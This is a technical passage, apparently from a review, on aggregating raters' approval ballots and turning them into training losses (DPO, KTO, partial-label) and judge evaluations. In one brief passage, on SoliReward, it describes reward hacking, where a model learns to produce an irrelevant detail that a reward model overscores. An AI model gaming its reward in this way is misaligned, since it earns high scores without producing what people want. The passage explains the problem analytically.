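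Allouche and colleagues tested this with a football quiz. They showed 76 people 15 pictures from matches between five clubs and asked them to mark every team they could see. The method alternated between estimating the raters' reliability and estimating the answers, much as Dawid and Skene's does. It was more accurate than either accepting the teams that most people had marked or choosing the most common ballot. Each picture showed one or two teams, and restricting the method's answers to that number improved it further. The quiz suited this approach particularly well because the participants were sharply divided into experts and people who knew little.

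The method works only when there is a fact that raters can be right or wrong about. If raters are asked which birthday messages are acceptable, a strict rater hasn't missed anything, but the method would treat their higher standard as a source of error.

### Mistakes that raters share

All these rules assume that raters make mistakes independently. If many raters share a misconception, the rules count it as many separate pieces of evidence. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses how much shared influence approval counting can tolerate. In its model, each rater copies a common source, such as a misleading website, with probability π and otherwise judges independently.

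Let Δ be the margin by which raters, when they judge for themselves, are more likely to approve the right option than any other. The theorem guarantees that accuracy approaches 100% as raters are added if π is below Δ/(1 + Δ). If Δ is 0.3, this limit is 0.23. When the source is as accurate as the raters, a π of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 between any two raters' approvals of the right option.

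Karge's example has 100 raters, five options, a margin of 0.3 and a source that approves the right option half the time. If raters copy the source 10% of the time, the right option has at least a 48% chance of winning. Without copying, the same formula gives at least 96%, so even this small amount of copying halves the guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and real groups may do better.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlation reduces the value of a panel of LLM judges. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

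n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine language models, since superseded, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the figure above 2.6. Human annotators were less alike, with figures of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets Kohli used.

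The nine models' majority answer was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. On 51 of the 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong, so no weighting of their answers could have recovered the right one. Each model had given a single choice. Approval ballots might have kept the right answer for some of these questions, but only if at least one model had marked it as possible.

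Estimating reliability from agreement can make shared mistakes worse. If seven of ten raters believe the same myth, the provisional answers will follow the seven, and the three who know better will appear unreliable. In the football quiz, Allouche and colleagues initially gave more weight to people whose ballots resembled other people's, reasoning that accurate raters tend to agree while inaccurate ones make different mistakes. This would backfire if most of the inaccurate raters made the same mistake.

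Some rules account for correlation between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a rule that assumes independence can give the wrong label a probability close to 1, even if it uses the correct error rate for every judge. The paper also proves that in some situations such a rule keeps making errors however many judges the developer adds, while a rule that uses the correlations becomes almost perfect.

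For instance, suppose judges nearly always give toxic outputs the same label, though sometimes the wrong one, but disagree about harmless outputs. Near-unanimity in either direction would then suggest that an output is toxic, which a rule that only adds up votes would miss.

Balasubramanian and colleagues' method was more accurate than the standard rules on three real tasks, which involved judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. It can give less weight to judges who tend to repeat each other's answers. But if all the raters share a misconception, their agreement can look the same as agreement on the truth. The developer then needs outside evidence, such as gold questions on the same subject, to tell the difference.

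## How do approvals become training data for an AI system?

Training a model on raters' ballots requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores or probabilities fit the raters' responses. Training adjusts the model to reduce this number. Developers can choose among several losses for approval ballots, which differ mainly in what they assume about the outputs a rater left unmarked.

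### From one ballot to preference pairs

Suppose a rater sees four outputs, A, B, C and D, and approves A and C. The most common training methods need preference pairs, in which one output is marked as better than another for the same prompt. This ballot yields four pairs: A over B, A over D, C over B and C over D. It yields no pair for A and C, or for B and D.

If the same rater had to make a forced single choice and picked A, the developer would get three pairs: A over B, A over C and A over D. The rater may not believe that A is better than C, and the developer would not get the pairs C over B and C over D.

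A ballot that approves k of K outputs yields k(K − k) pairs, and a single choice yields K − 1. For example, a ballot that approves five of ten outputs yields 25 pairs, compared with nine from a single choice. A ballot that approves everything or nothing yields no pairs.

The four pairs from the example are not independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who knows that they come from an approval ballot can work out all four from two of them. "A over B" means that the rater approved A and not B, and "C over D" means that the rater approved C and not D, so the other two pairs follow. If the rater missed a factual error in A, that one mistake also makes both pairs in which A wins wrong.

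A developer who treats every pair as a separate judgment will therefore overestimate how much evidence there is. Ballots that approve about half the outputs will also have the most influence on training, because they produce the most pairs. Dividing each pair's loss by k(K − k) gives every ballot the same total weight. The developer should also keep all the pairs from one prompt together when setting aside test data, or some of the test outputs will also appear in the training data.

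*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 preference pairs drawn from 2,243 prompts. Most prompts have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones, so an error in one accepted response would usually affect two or three pairs. Experts wrote the accepted response in 91% of the pairs.

### Training on pairs

The standard loss for pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. A reward model gives each output a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

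P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A is 2 points ahead. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser). Training on the example ballot raises the scores of A and C and lowers those of B and D.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same formula but replaces the reward model's score r with β × s, where β is a constant. The term s is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of producing the output and the probability under a fixed reference version, usually the model before this training. If the model has become twice as likely to write A, s is ln 2, or about 0.69.

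Bradley-Terry training on approval ballots assumes that every unmarked output is worse than every marked one, but not that the unmarked outputs are bad.

The missing comparison between A and C can later lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without producing what people want. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for AI-generated video, points out that pairs of good and bad outputs don't limit how much scores vary among the good ones. The reward model might give A a score of 3 and C a score of 30 because of some irrelevant detail, and the loss would hardly change. A video model trained on these scores would then learn to produce that detail.

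### Should two approved outputs count as a tie?

One way to keep the scores of A and C close together is to record them as a tie. The Bradley-Terry model has no room for ties, but statisticians extended it in the 1960s and 1970s. Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't perceive a difference in quality smaller than some threshold α. In their model, with d for the difference in scores, r_A − r_B,

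- P(A beats B) = σ(d − α)
- P(B beats A) = σ(−d − α)
- P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α).

With α = ln 3, two outputs with equal scores tie half the time. If output A scores 2 points higher than output B, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25%. Davidson's model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In both models, the loss for a tied pair is smallest when the two scores are equal.

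Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence, scored them automatically, and used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. The versions of DPO that allow for ties did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while changing the model less.

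They also became much better at recognising ties. On new Chinese-to-English translations, the Rao-Kupper version recognised 72% of ties, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs. It recognised fewer clear preferences, 75% compared with 87%.

Other results are mixed. According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video reward model trained with plain Bradley-Terry often gives tied videos quite different scores, and a loss that allows for ties brings those scores closer. *RENEW* (2026) counted ties as half a win for each side when training models to predict what happens next in puzzle environments, and the effects were small and varied in direction. *EditReward* (2025) reports steadier training after splitting each tie between two edited images into two pairs with opposite winners, for instance when one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. But if the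 reward model gives each image only one score, the two pairs have the same effect as half a win for each side, because their combined loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

None of these ties came from approval ballots, and approving two outputs is weaker evidence that they are equal than calling them a tie. A rater who approves two birthday messages may still clearly prefer one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found something similar with GPT-5 as the judge, scoring each output separately from 0 to 100. The study tested 3,662 pairs that had received equal scores even though one output was better by its reference measure. When GPT-5 compared the two outputs directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy.

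Recording a tie makes even less sense on questions of fact, because a rater who marks both Jupiter and Saturn knows that one of them is wrong. The unapproved answers, B and D, aren't necessarily equal either, since one may be slightly flawed and the other useless. It is usually safer to leave the A-C and B-D pairs out of the training data, or to ask the rater to compare them.

### A separate label for each output

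A developer can also skip the pairs and give each output its own label. The ballot then becomes four training examples: A and C are good, and B and D are bad. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on labels like these. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a version of the loss that can be written as

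- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(s − z₀))) for a good output
- λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))) for a bad output.

Here s is the same logarithm as in DPO, and z₀ is a reference point. Training makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely. The developer can adjust the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate if raters approve far fewer outputs than they leave unmarked.

KTO can learn from full and empty ballots, which yield no pairs. It also avoids a problem DPO has with nearly identical outputs. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed on examples of software use in which the good and bad outputs often differed only in the value of one parameter. DPO's gradient, which determines how each example changes the model, subtracts a term for the bad output from a similar term for the good one. If the outputs are nearly identical, the two terms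 almost cancel.

KTO and DPO can perform about equally well when they have the same data. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on programs that had passed or failed automatic tests. In one comparison, KTO scored higher than DPO on five of seven measures, but no difference was larger than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A later method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), treats the labels as an ordinary classification problem. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes how it uses the model's own log-ratio to predict whether an output is good. In its simplest form, with r again standing for β × s, the loss is −ln σ(r) for a good output and −ln σ(−r) for a bad one. These two losses always add up to at least the DPO loss for the same pair, because

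σ(r_good) × σ(−r_bad) ≤ σ(r_good − r_bad).

A model that fits the separate labels well must therefore also rank the good output above the bad one.

Mistakes in the ballots can affect training much more under BCO than under KTO. Suppose a rater never read B, a good output, so B was wrongly labeled "bad". If the model already rates B as clearly good, with r − z₀ = 5, BCO's gradient for that label is about 150 times as large as KTO's, so BCO reduces the model's preference for B much more. But KTO also changes the model very little when the label is correct and the model is badly wrong.

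Both methods assume that an unmarked output is bad. This is stronger than what Bradley-Terry assumes, and it's risky for tick lists because people often leave acceptable options blank.

### When only one answer is correct

If the instruction was "mark every answer that could be correct", it would be a mistake to label both Jupiter and Saturn as good. A partial-label loss is a better fit. If S is the set of answers the rater approved and p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, the loss is

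−ln Σ p(y), where the sum runs over the answers in S.

Suppose the model gives Jupiter 50%, Saturn 20%, Earth 20% and Venus 10%. If a rater approved Jupiter and Saturn, the loss is −ln(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.36. The loss depends only on the total probability of the approved answers, so it would be the same if the model gave Jupiter 20% and Saturn 50%, and it would be zero if the two added up to 100%.

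Several ballots together can narrow the answer down. For the two ballots in the cheetah example, the combined loss is

−ln(p_cheetah + p_leopard) − ln(p_cheetah + p_jaguar),

which is zero only if the model gives "cheetah" 100%. If the developer instead split each rater's vote evenly between the two labels, the best fit would be 50% for "cheetah" and 25% for each of the others. The partial-label loss does better here because it treats each ballot as a constraint on one right answer rather than as two half-votes.

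If every rater who approves "cheetah" also approves "leopard", the model can satisfy the loss with either label, and training tends to strengthen whichever label already has the higher probability. In the planet example, the first training step has the same effect as a label that is 71% Jupiter and 29% Saturn, because the model's probabilities for them are in the ratio 5 to 2.

The partial-label loss assumes that every unmarked answer is wrong. But a rater might approve A and C without reading B, when B was the best output or the only correct answer. The table shows how that omission affects each method.

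| Training method | Assumption about B and D | Effect of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry pairs | worse than A and C | two of four pairs are false |
| Pairs and ties | worse than A and C, and equal to each other | three of six comparisons are false |
| Good/bad labels | bad | one of four labels is false |
| Partial-label loss | certainly wrong | probability moves away from the right answer |

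The developer could limit the damage by excluding an unmarked output from training when there is no sign that the rater opened or read it.

### Is the best output good enough?

Pairwise comparisons can show which output is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If a reward model's scores for a prompt all rise by 10 points, the differences between them stay the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry loss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as an identifiability problem because pairwise data determine only differences in reward.

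This matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N outputs and delivers the one with the highest score. If all N are bad, the user gets the least bad one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving raters the option to reject every output. They fix the score of this option at 0, so the probability that a rater picks output i is

e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j)),

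where R is an output's score, the sum covers all the outputs on offer, and the 1 stands for the option to reject them all. An output with a score above 0 is good enough.

Suppose A scores 1 and B scores −1. The model predicts that 67% of raters pick A, 9% pick B and 24% reject both. If both scores were 3 points lower, 87% would reject both. Bradley-Terry gives A an 88% chance of beating B in either case.

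Rho and Lee tested the idea on generated film reviews. In place of human raters, they used an automatic measure of how positive each review was, with random noise added. They counted false acceptances, where the reward model rated the chosen review as good enough but the review's true score was too low. On 1,000 prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 with one review per prompt to 210 with 32, because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad review that the reward model overrates. Rho and Lee then generated the reviews in two batches of 16, stopped after the first batch if a review passed, and required a higher score after the second batch. This cut false acceptances to 63, while average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

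An approval ballot gives the developer more information about which outputs are acceptable than a single choice with a "reject all" button. A rater who picks A as the single choice shows that A is acceptable, but not whether C is too. On an approval ballot, the rater judges all four outputs.

### One threshold for each rater

These verdicts depend on each rater's acceptability threshold. A simple model gives each output i a quality q_i and each rater j a threshold t_j:

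P(rater j approves output i) = σ(q_i − t_j).

Test designers use the same formula, called the Rasch model, with a test taker's ability in place of quality and a question's difficulty in place of the threshold. The table shows the chance of approval for a strict rater with a threshold of 1.5 and a lenient one with a threshold of −1.

| Output | Quality | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
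| A | 2 | 62% | 95% |
| C | 1 | 38% | 88% |
| B | 0 | 18% | 73% |
| D | −2 | 3% | 27% |

The lenient rater is more likely to approve B than the strict rater is to approve A. If the strict rater saw only A and the lenient rater saw only B, a developer who ignored the thresholds would probably conclude that B was better.

Pairs from the same ballot avoid this problem. Suppose a rater approves exactly one of A and B. The odds that it is A are e^(q_A − t) to e^(q_B − t), and the threshold cancels out, which leaves

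P(A approved, given exactly one of A and B) = σ(q_A − q_B).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, and it gives 88% for both raters. So pairs are the better choice if the developer only wants to rank outputs. But because the thresholds cancel, the developer can't tell from the pairs whether an output is good enough.

To keep that information, the developer can train a reward model and estimate the thresholds at the same time. The loss is −ln σ(r − t_j) for each output rater j approved, and −ln σ(t_j − r) for each one they rejected. Adding the same number to every score and threshold wouldn't change the loss, so the developer has to fix one value, such as by setting the average threshold to 0. An output with a score of 0 then has an even chance of approval from a rater with the average threshold. Raters also need to judge some of the same outputs, or at least a random selection of similar ones.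 Otherwise the developer can't distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to get bad outputs.

The dataset must also record who cast each ballot. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that without rater identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can fit the same pairwise percentages. Approvals have a similar problem. If half of all raters approve an output, every rater might be undecided about it, or half might be strict and half lenient.

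A rater's threshold can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. When they compared each voter only with themselves, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, although they identified voters by network address, and the same address may not always mean the same person.

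Measured changes in the prompts and the website didn't explain the rise. Voters may have raised their thresholds as better models appeared, or they may have become better at noticing flaws, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Meanwhile, the share of decisive votes going to the stronger model showed no trend in 2024.

A "good" label from 2023 may therefore reflect a lower standard than one from 2024, so pooling them could mix two standards. One remedy is to measure the drift by keeping some fixed models or outputs in the rating queue. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking raters for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability, which would record the ranking and the threshold directly.

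### What datasets do with ties and rejections

Developers often discard these judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released for training reward models. Three to five annotators compared two responses to each prompt. They could rate either one slightly better, better or much better, or choose "Neither response is valid", but they could not choose a tie.

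The researchers removed every comparison for which at least one annotator had chosen "Neither response is valid", so one annotator could overrule four others. If each of five annotators chose the option by mistake 2% of the time, the developer would lose almost 10% of the comparisons to these mistakes. More importantly, the reward model is never trained on the cases in which annotators agreed that both responses were unacceptable. Rho and Lee note that an earlier dataset in the series, HelpSteer2-Preference, also used the label only to clean the data.

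For the remaining comparisons, Wang and colleagues averaged the three ratings that agreed most and rounded the result to a whole number. The result can be a tie if, for example, two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. So these ties reflect mild disagreement rather than a shared view that the responses are equal. The researchers published the ties but didn't use them to train reward models.

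Discarding ties can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a set of rules to compare answers to legal questions, and only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons remained after ties were removed. Meta's developers also left out pairs of similar responses when they trained the Llama 3 language models with DPO, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues, who found that ties made ordinary DPO worse. Leaving ties out was therefore a reasonable choice for that method.

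Some annotation projects record ties separately from rejections. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators choose "Tie" if two responses were equally good, or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second label, like the "No/Unsure" option in Civil Comments, still mixes rejection with doubt, even though only a rejection is evidence against the responses.

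### What arena votes mean

Public arenas nearly offer an approval ballot over two outputs. During the period Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied, Chatbot Arena had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Visitors to the site, now called Arena, vote for the response they prefer, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026. NVIDIA has an arena tool with five levels of preference, including a tie, and separate options to mark both outputs as bad or skip the comparison. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, uses a forced single choice and explicitly disallows skips.

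A "both are bad" vote corresponds to an empty approval ballot, but the other votes are harder to convert into approvals. A visitor who finds both answers acceptable and prefers A will press "A is better", which doesn't show that B was acceptable too. A "tie" doesn't necessarily mean that both answers are good, since they can be equally mediocre. A "both are good" button would be clearer, though visitors with a slight preference would still have to choose between reporting that preference and reporting that both answers are good.

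Researchers disagree about what to infer about two models from a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested rating systems that normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. The systems predicted later votes 0.5% to 3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored draws when updating ratings, even though draws were among the results to predict. Draws were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were hardly more common between models with similar ratings.

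*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found the opposite on that last point. Among pairs of models with many votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs that were almost evenly matched. Ties also seem to be more common between similar models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), 44% of votes between two versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

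Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers count as a tie. In the data that Chen, Zheng and Zhu used, 18.7% of all votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Together they make up about 36%, close to the 30% to 40% that Tang and colleagues report for draws as a single category. Some older leaderboard code, quoted in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Human level representation?*, also counted both kinds of vote as half a win for each model. But two good answers to an easy question and two bad answers to a hard one are opposite results. A developer who trains on arena votes should keep the two kinds of vote separate and treat "both are bad" as two negative labels instead of a tie.

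## Does asking for approvals improve models or their evaluation?

The best evidence concerns evaluation. As described earlier, Guerdan and colleagues found that LLM judges selected on single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected on response sets. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks and did not train any model on the ratings. A limited search found no trial that compared reward models trained on people's approvals with ones trained on their single choices at equal cost, so the evidence on training comes from studies of other ways to record doubt.

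### Testing the judges

The tasks came from published datasets in which people had already given single-choice ratings, for example of whether a comment is toxic, a summary is fluent, or one sentence follows from another. Some tasks had three human ratings per item and others had 100. Guerdan and colleagues describe the procedure in an earlier version of the paper, which covers eight judges:

1. Each judge rated every item ten times with a single choice and ten times with a response set.
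2. The researchers estimated people's response sets from their single choices.
3. They ranked the judges by their agreement with the human ratings, using some measures that compare single choices and others that compare response sets.
4. They tested the top judge on each measure at two practical jobs, and calculated how far it fell short of the best judge for that job.

The estimate in step 2 depends on β (beta), the probability that a rater who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have marked the positive one on a response set. If 35% of raters pick "toxic" and β is 0.3, then 35% + 0.3 × 65% = 54.5% of raters would mark "toxic" on a response set. If β is 0, the estimate stays at 35%, because no rater who picked "not toxic" would also have marked "toxic".

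The two jobs were content filtering, in which the judge decides which outputs to block, and prevalence estimation, in which it estimates how many outputs have some property. In both, an output counts as toxic if the share of raters who would mark "toxic" reaches a cut-off. The table shows an invented example with a cut-off of 50% and a β of 0.3.

| Output | People who pick "toxic" | People who would mark "toxic" | How often the judge marks "toxic" | Decision from people's ratings | Decision from the judge's ratings |
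|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 37% | 20% | allow | allow |
| 2 | 35% | 54.5% | 40% | block | allow |
| 3 | 60% | 72% | 80% | block | block |

The judge makes the right filtering decision for two of the three outputs. It also underestimates the prevalence of toxic outputs, counting one instead of two. If β were 0, people would also allow output 2, and the judge would be right for all three.

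A judge can also estimate prevalence accurately while filtering badly. If it blocked outputs 1 and 2, its prevalence estimate would be exactly right, but two of its three filtering decisions would be wrong.

### What single choices got wrong

The judges answered in both formats, so Guerdan and colleagues could measure each judge's β, or how often a judge who chose "no" when forced to pick one answer also accepted "yes" when allowed to pick both. For the fluency of summaries, β varied widely between judges, from about 0.10 to 0.53.

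The researchers did not know β for people, so they tried a range of values based on those they had found for the judges. As people's β rose, single choices became worse at predicting which judge would do the practical jobs well. Measures that use only the most common rating for each item, such as the share of items on which the judge matches the majority, selected poor judges even when β was small. The best measure that uses the full spread of single choices did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

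On summary fluency, one of these measures ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at estimating prevalence. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, however, a standard single-choice measure picked the best judge for estimating prevalence. The 31% in the final version is the largest gap, so a typical developer would see a smaller one.

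For developers who have only single choices, the earlier version recommends a form of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But the project's code page, by Guerdan and colleagues, recommends a related measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence. A developer could calculate both and, if the best judge differs between them, treat that as a reason to collect response sets.

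### Repairing old data with 100 double ratings

In the experiments, 100 double ratings, each consisting of a single choice and a response set for the same item, were enough to estimate β. Judges selected using this estimate were almost as good as those selected using the exact value. An appendix to the earlier version gives the number of double ratings as 200.

An estimate from 100 double ratings is still rough. If 60 of the single choices are "no" and the estimated β is 0.3, the margin of error for β is about 12 percentage points. For an output with 65% "no", the estimated share of raters who would mark "yes" could then be off by nearly 8 points. This could easily change a filtering decision near the cut-off, but a developer may still be able to tell a good judge from a poor one.

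### Modelled people

The study's main limitation is that it modelled the human response sets from single choices instead of collecting them. The code for the final version still reconstructs them with β. The researchers also simulated the double ratings they used to test the repair. The simulation gave every item in a task the same β, as the repair assumes, so the experiments don't test that assumption.

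The benchmark also favours response sets by design, because the practical jobs define the right decision by how many people would mark an option. That standard is reasonable for a developer who wants to block anything that many people could consider toxic. One who wants to block only what most people would call toxic if forced to choose needs a different benchmark, and single choices might then select the better judge.

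For the toxicity task, the researchers chose comments that divided raters, so the format probably matters less on an ordinary mix of comments. The judges in the earlier version are also old models, and newer ones may handle unclear cases differently.

Real response sets would also contain mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues report that even hurried, noisy response sets rank judges reliably, but their simulations assumed that raters' errors were unrelated to the differences between judges. Raters using tick lists tend to err in one direction, by marking too few options. Suppose half of all raters would mark "toxic" after careful reading, but a fifth of those overlook it, so only 40% mark it. A judge that marks "toxic" 40% of the time would then score better than one that marks it 50% of the time, even though the second judge matches the careful raters exactly.

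A study could settle much of this by having real people answer some of the same 11 tasks in both formats, a few days apart so that they don't repeat their first answer. The researchers could then measure β directly and check whether it varies between items.

### Classifiers trained on labels that record doubt

Researchers have collected richer answers from real people mainly for image classifiers. Collins and colleagues (2022) asked people for probabilities and second choices. They needed far fewer people per image, but the advantage was unclear once they counted the time each answer took.

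Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, used a format closer to an approval ballot. They showed 480 people images of digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They chose this over a tick list to discourage satisficing. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and others were artificial blends of two digits. Each image had about six raters.

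The researchers turned the answers into soft labels, which give a probability for each digit. If someone answered "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, one version counted "unsure" as half a "yes", giving 4 a probability of 67% and 9 a probability of 33%. Another version counted both answers equally. The soft label for an image was the average over its raters. A rater who rejected all ten digits counted towards an extra category, "not a digit".

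New ratings can improve a dataset simply by correcting wrong labels, which makes it hard to tell whether recording raters' doubt also helps. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore compared soft labels, which record that doubt, with majority labels from the same ratings. Switching to the new majority labels alone changed about 33% of the blended images' original labels, which a model had generated, compared with about 3% for MNIST.

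On MNIST images that divided the raters, training on soft labels that counted "unsure" as half, instead of majority labels, increased accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for the simplest classifier and 3.9 for each of the other two. Accuracy was measured against MNIST's original labels. Pavlovic and colleagues see the larger benefit as better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results across training runs. But they measured calibration mainly by how closely a classifier's probabilities matched human soft labels, which favors classifiers trained on such labels.

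This is good evidence that developers should keep raters' doubts once they have collected them. It is weaker evidence for asking about doubt at all, because the majority labels came from the same detailed answers. A single-choice question would probably have been quicker, and raters could have used the time saved to label more images. Digits also have at most ten plausible labels and take only a moment to judge, whereas a rater may need several minutes to judge a chatbot's answer.

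### Preference models trained on sliders

The closest study to a direct trial is Du (2025), *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*. Fifteen professional annotators compared pairs of AI responses, with five assigned at random to each of three formats. One group picked the better response, and another used a five-point scale. The third used sliders to rate their support for each response and their opposition to it, from 0 to 100%. The two ratings could total at most 100%, and the remainder counted as hesitation.

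All three groups rated the same 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Du then trained preference models on each group's ratings and used those models to train language models.

| | Single choice | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per example | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| Accuracy of the preference model | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| Wins of the trained language model against a baseline | 62.3% | 65.1% | 69.9% |

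If these results hold up, recording doubt improves training and saves time. But with only five annotators per format, one or two unusually careful or quick people could produce much of the difference, and the model results come without margins of error. Surprisingly, setting sliders for two responses also took less time than picking one. Du suggests that annotators save effort when they don't have to settle difficult decisions, which is plausible but needs a test with many more people.

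The sliders also record how strongly an annotator supports a response, which approval ballots don't, so even a reliable advantage for sliders wouldn't mean that approvals share it.

### Ten labels each or ten times as many comparisons?

A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between learning more about each output and covering more outputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this choice in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained LLM judges to predict the probability that a member of some population would prefer one response to another. One training set had 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, and the other had 50,000 with one label each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the labels, taking on a randomly chosen persona for each one.

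With ten labels, the researchers could calculate the share that favoured B and train the judge to reproduce it. With one label, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of

1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the judge's stated probability that B is better, and y is 1 if the label favours B and 0 if it favours A. Suppose 70% of the population prefers B. A judge that states 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that states 1 gets only 0.70. No other number does better than 0.7, so a judge can learn how opinion divides even though every label is a plain A or B.

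Spreading the labels over more comparisons worked better with this reward. For the two models tested, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.076 rather than 0.097, and 0.089 rather than 0.114. But with a reward based on logarithms, the advantage almost disappeared for one model and reversed for the other. The training methods also differed between the two training sets, so the larger number of comparisons may not explain the whole difference.

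Raters could also spend the time that approvals take on extra comparisons. If an approval ballot takes twice as long as a single choice, it has to be more useful than two single choices on different prompts. The two formats measure different things, though, because extra single choices still don't show which other options raters considered reasonable.

### Choices that change after three days

Single choices are also less stable than they look. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions. Only one response in each pair used personal information about the participant. Participants could rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same".

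Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68% of the time.

| First answer | Same response favoured again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so random answers would have matched less than half the time. In the main study, participants answered "about the same" in roughly 18% of judgments. If they had done so equally often the second time and otherwise chosen at random, they would have favoured the same response as before 41% of the time.

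Ignoring "about the same" answers, we would expect a repeat rate of 68% if each choice matched the person's stable preference 80% of the time. The two choices agree when both match that preference (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or neither does (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). By this estimate, about one choice in five would go against the person's stable preference.

The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. With only 29 comparisons, the true rate for slight preferences could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unreliable and kept only the strong ones for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

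In Du's study, annotators judged a tenth of their examples again after a week. Self-agreement was 0.73 for single choices, 0.76 for the five-point scale and 0.84 for sliders. These figures are hard to compare because agreement means something different for a slider than for a choice between two responses.

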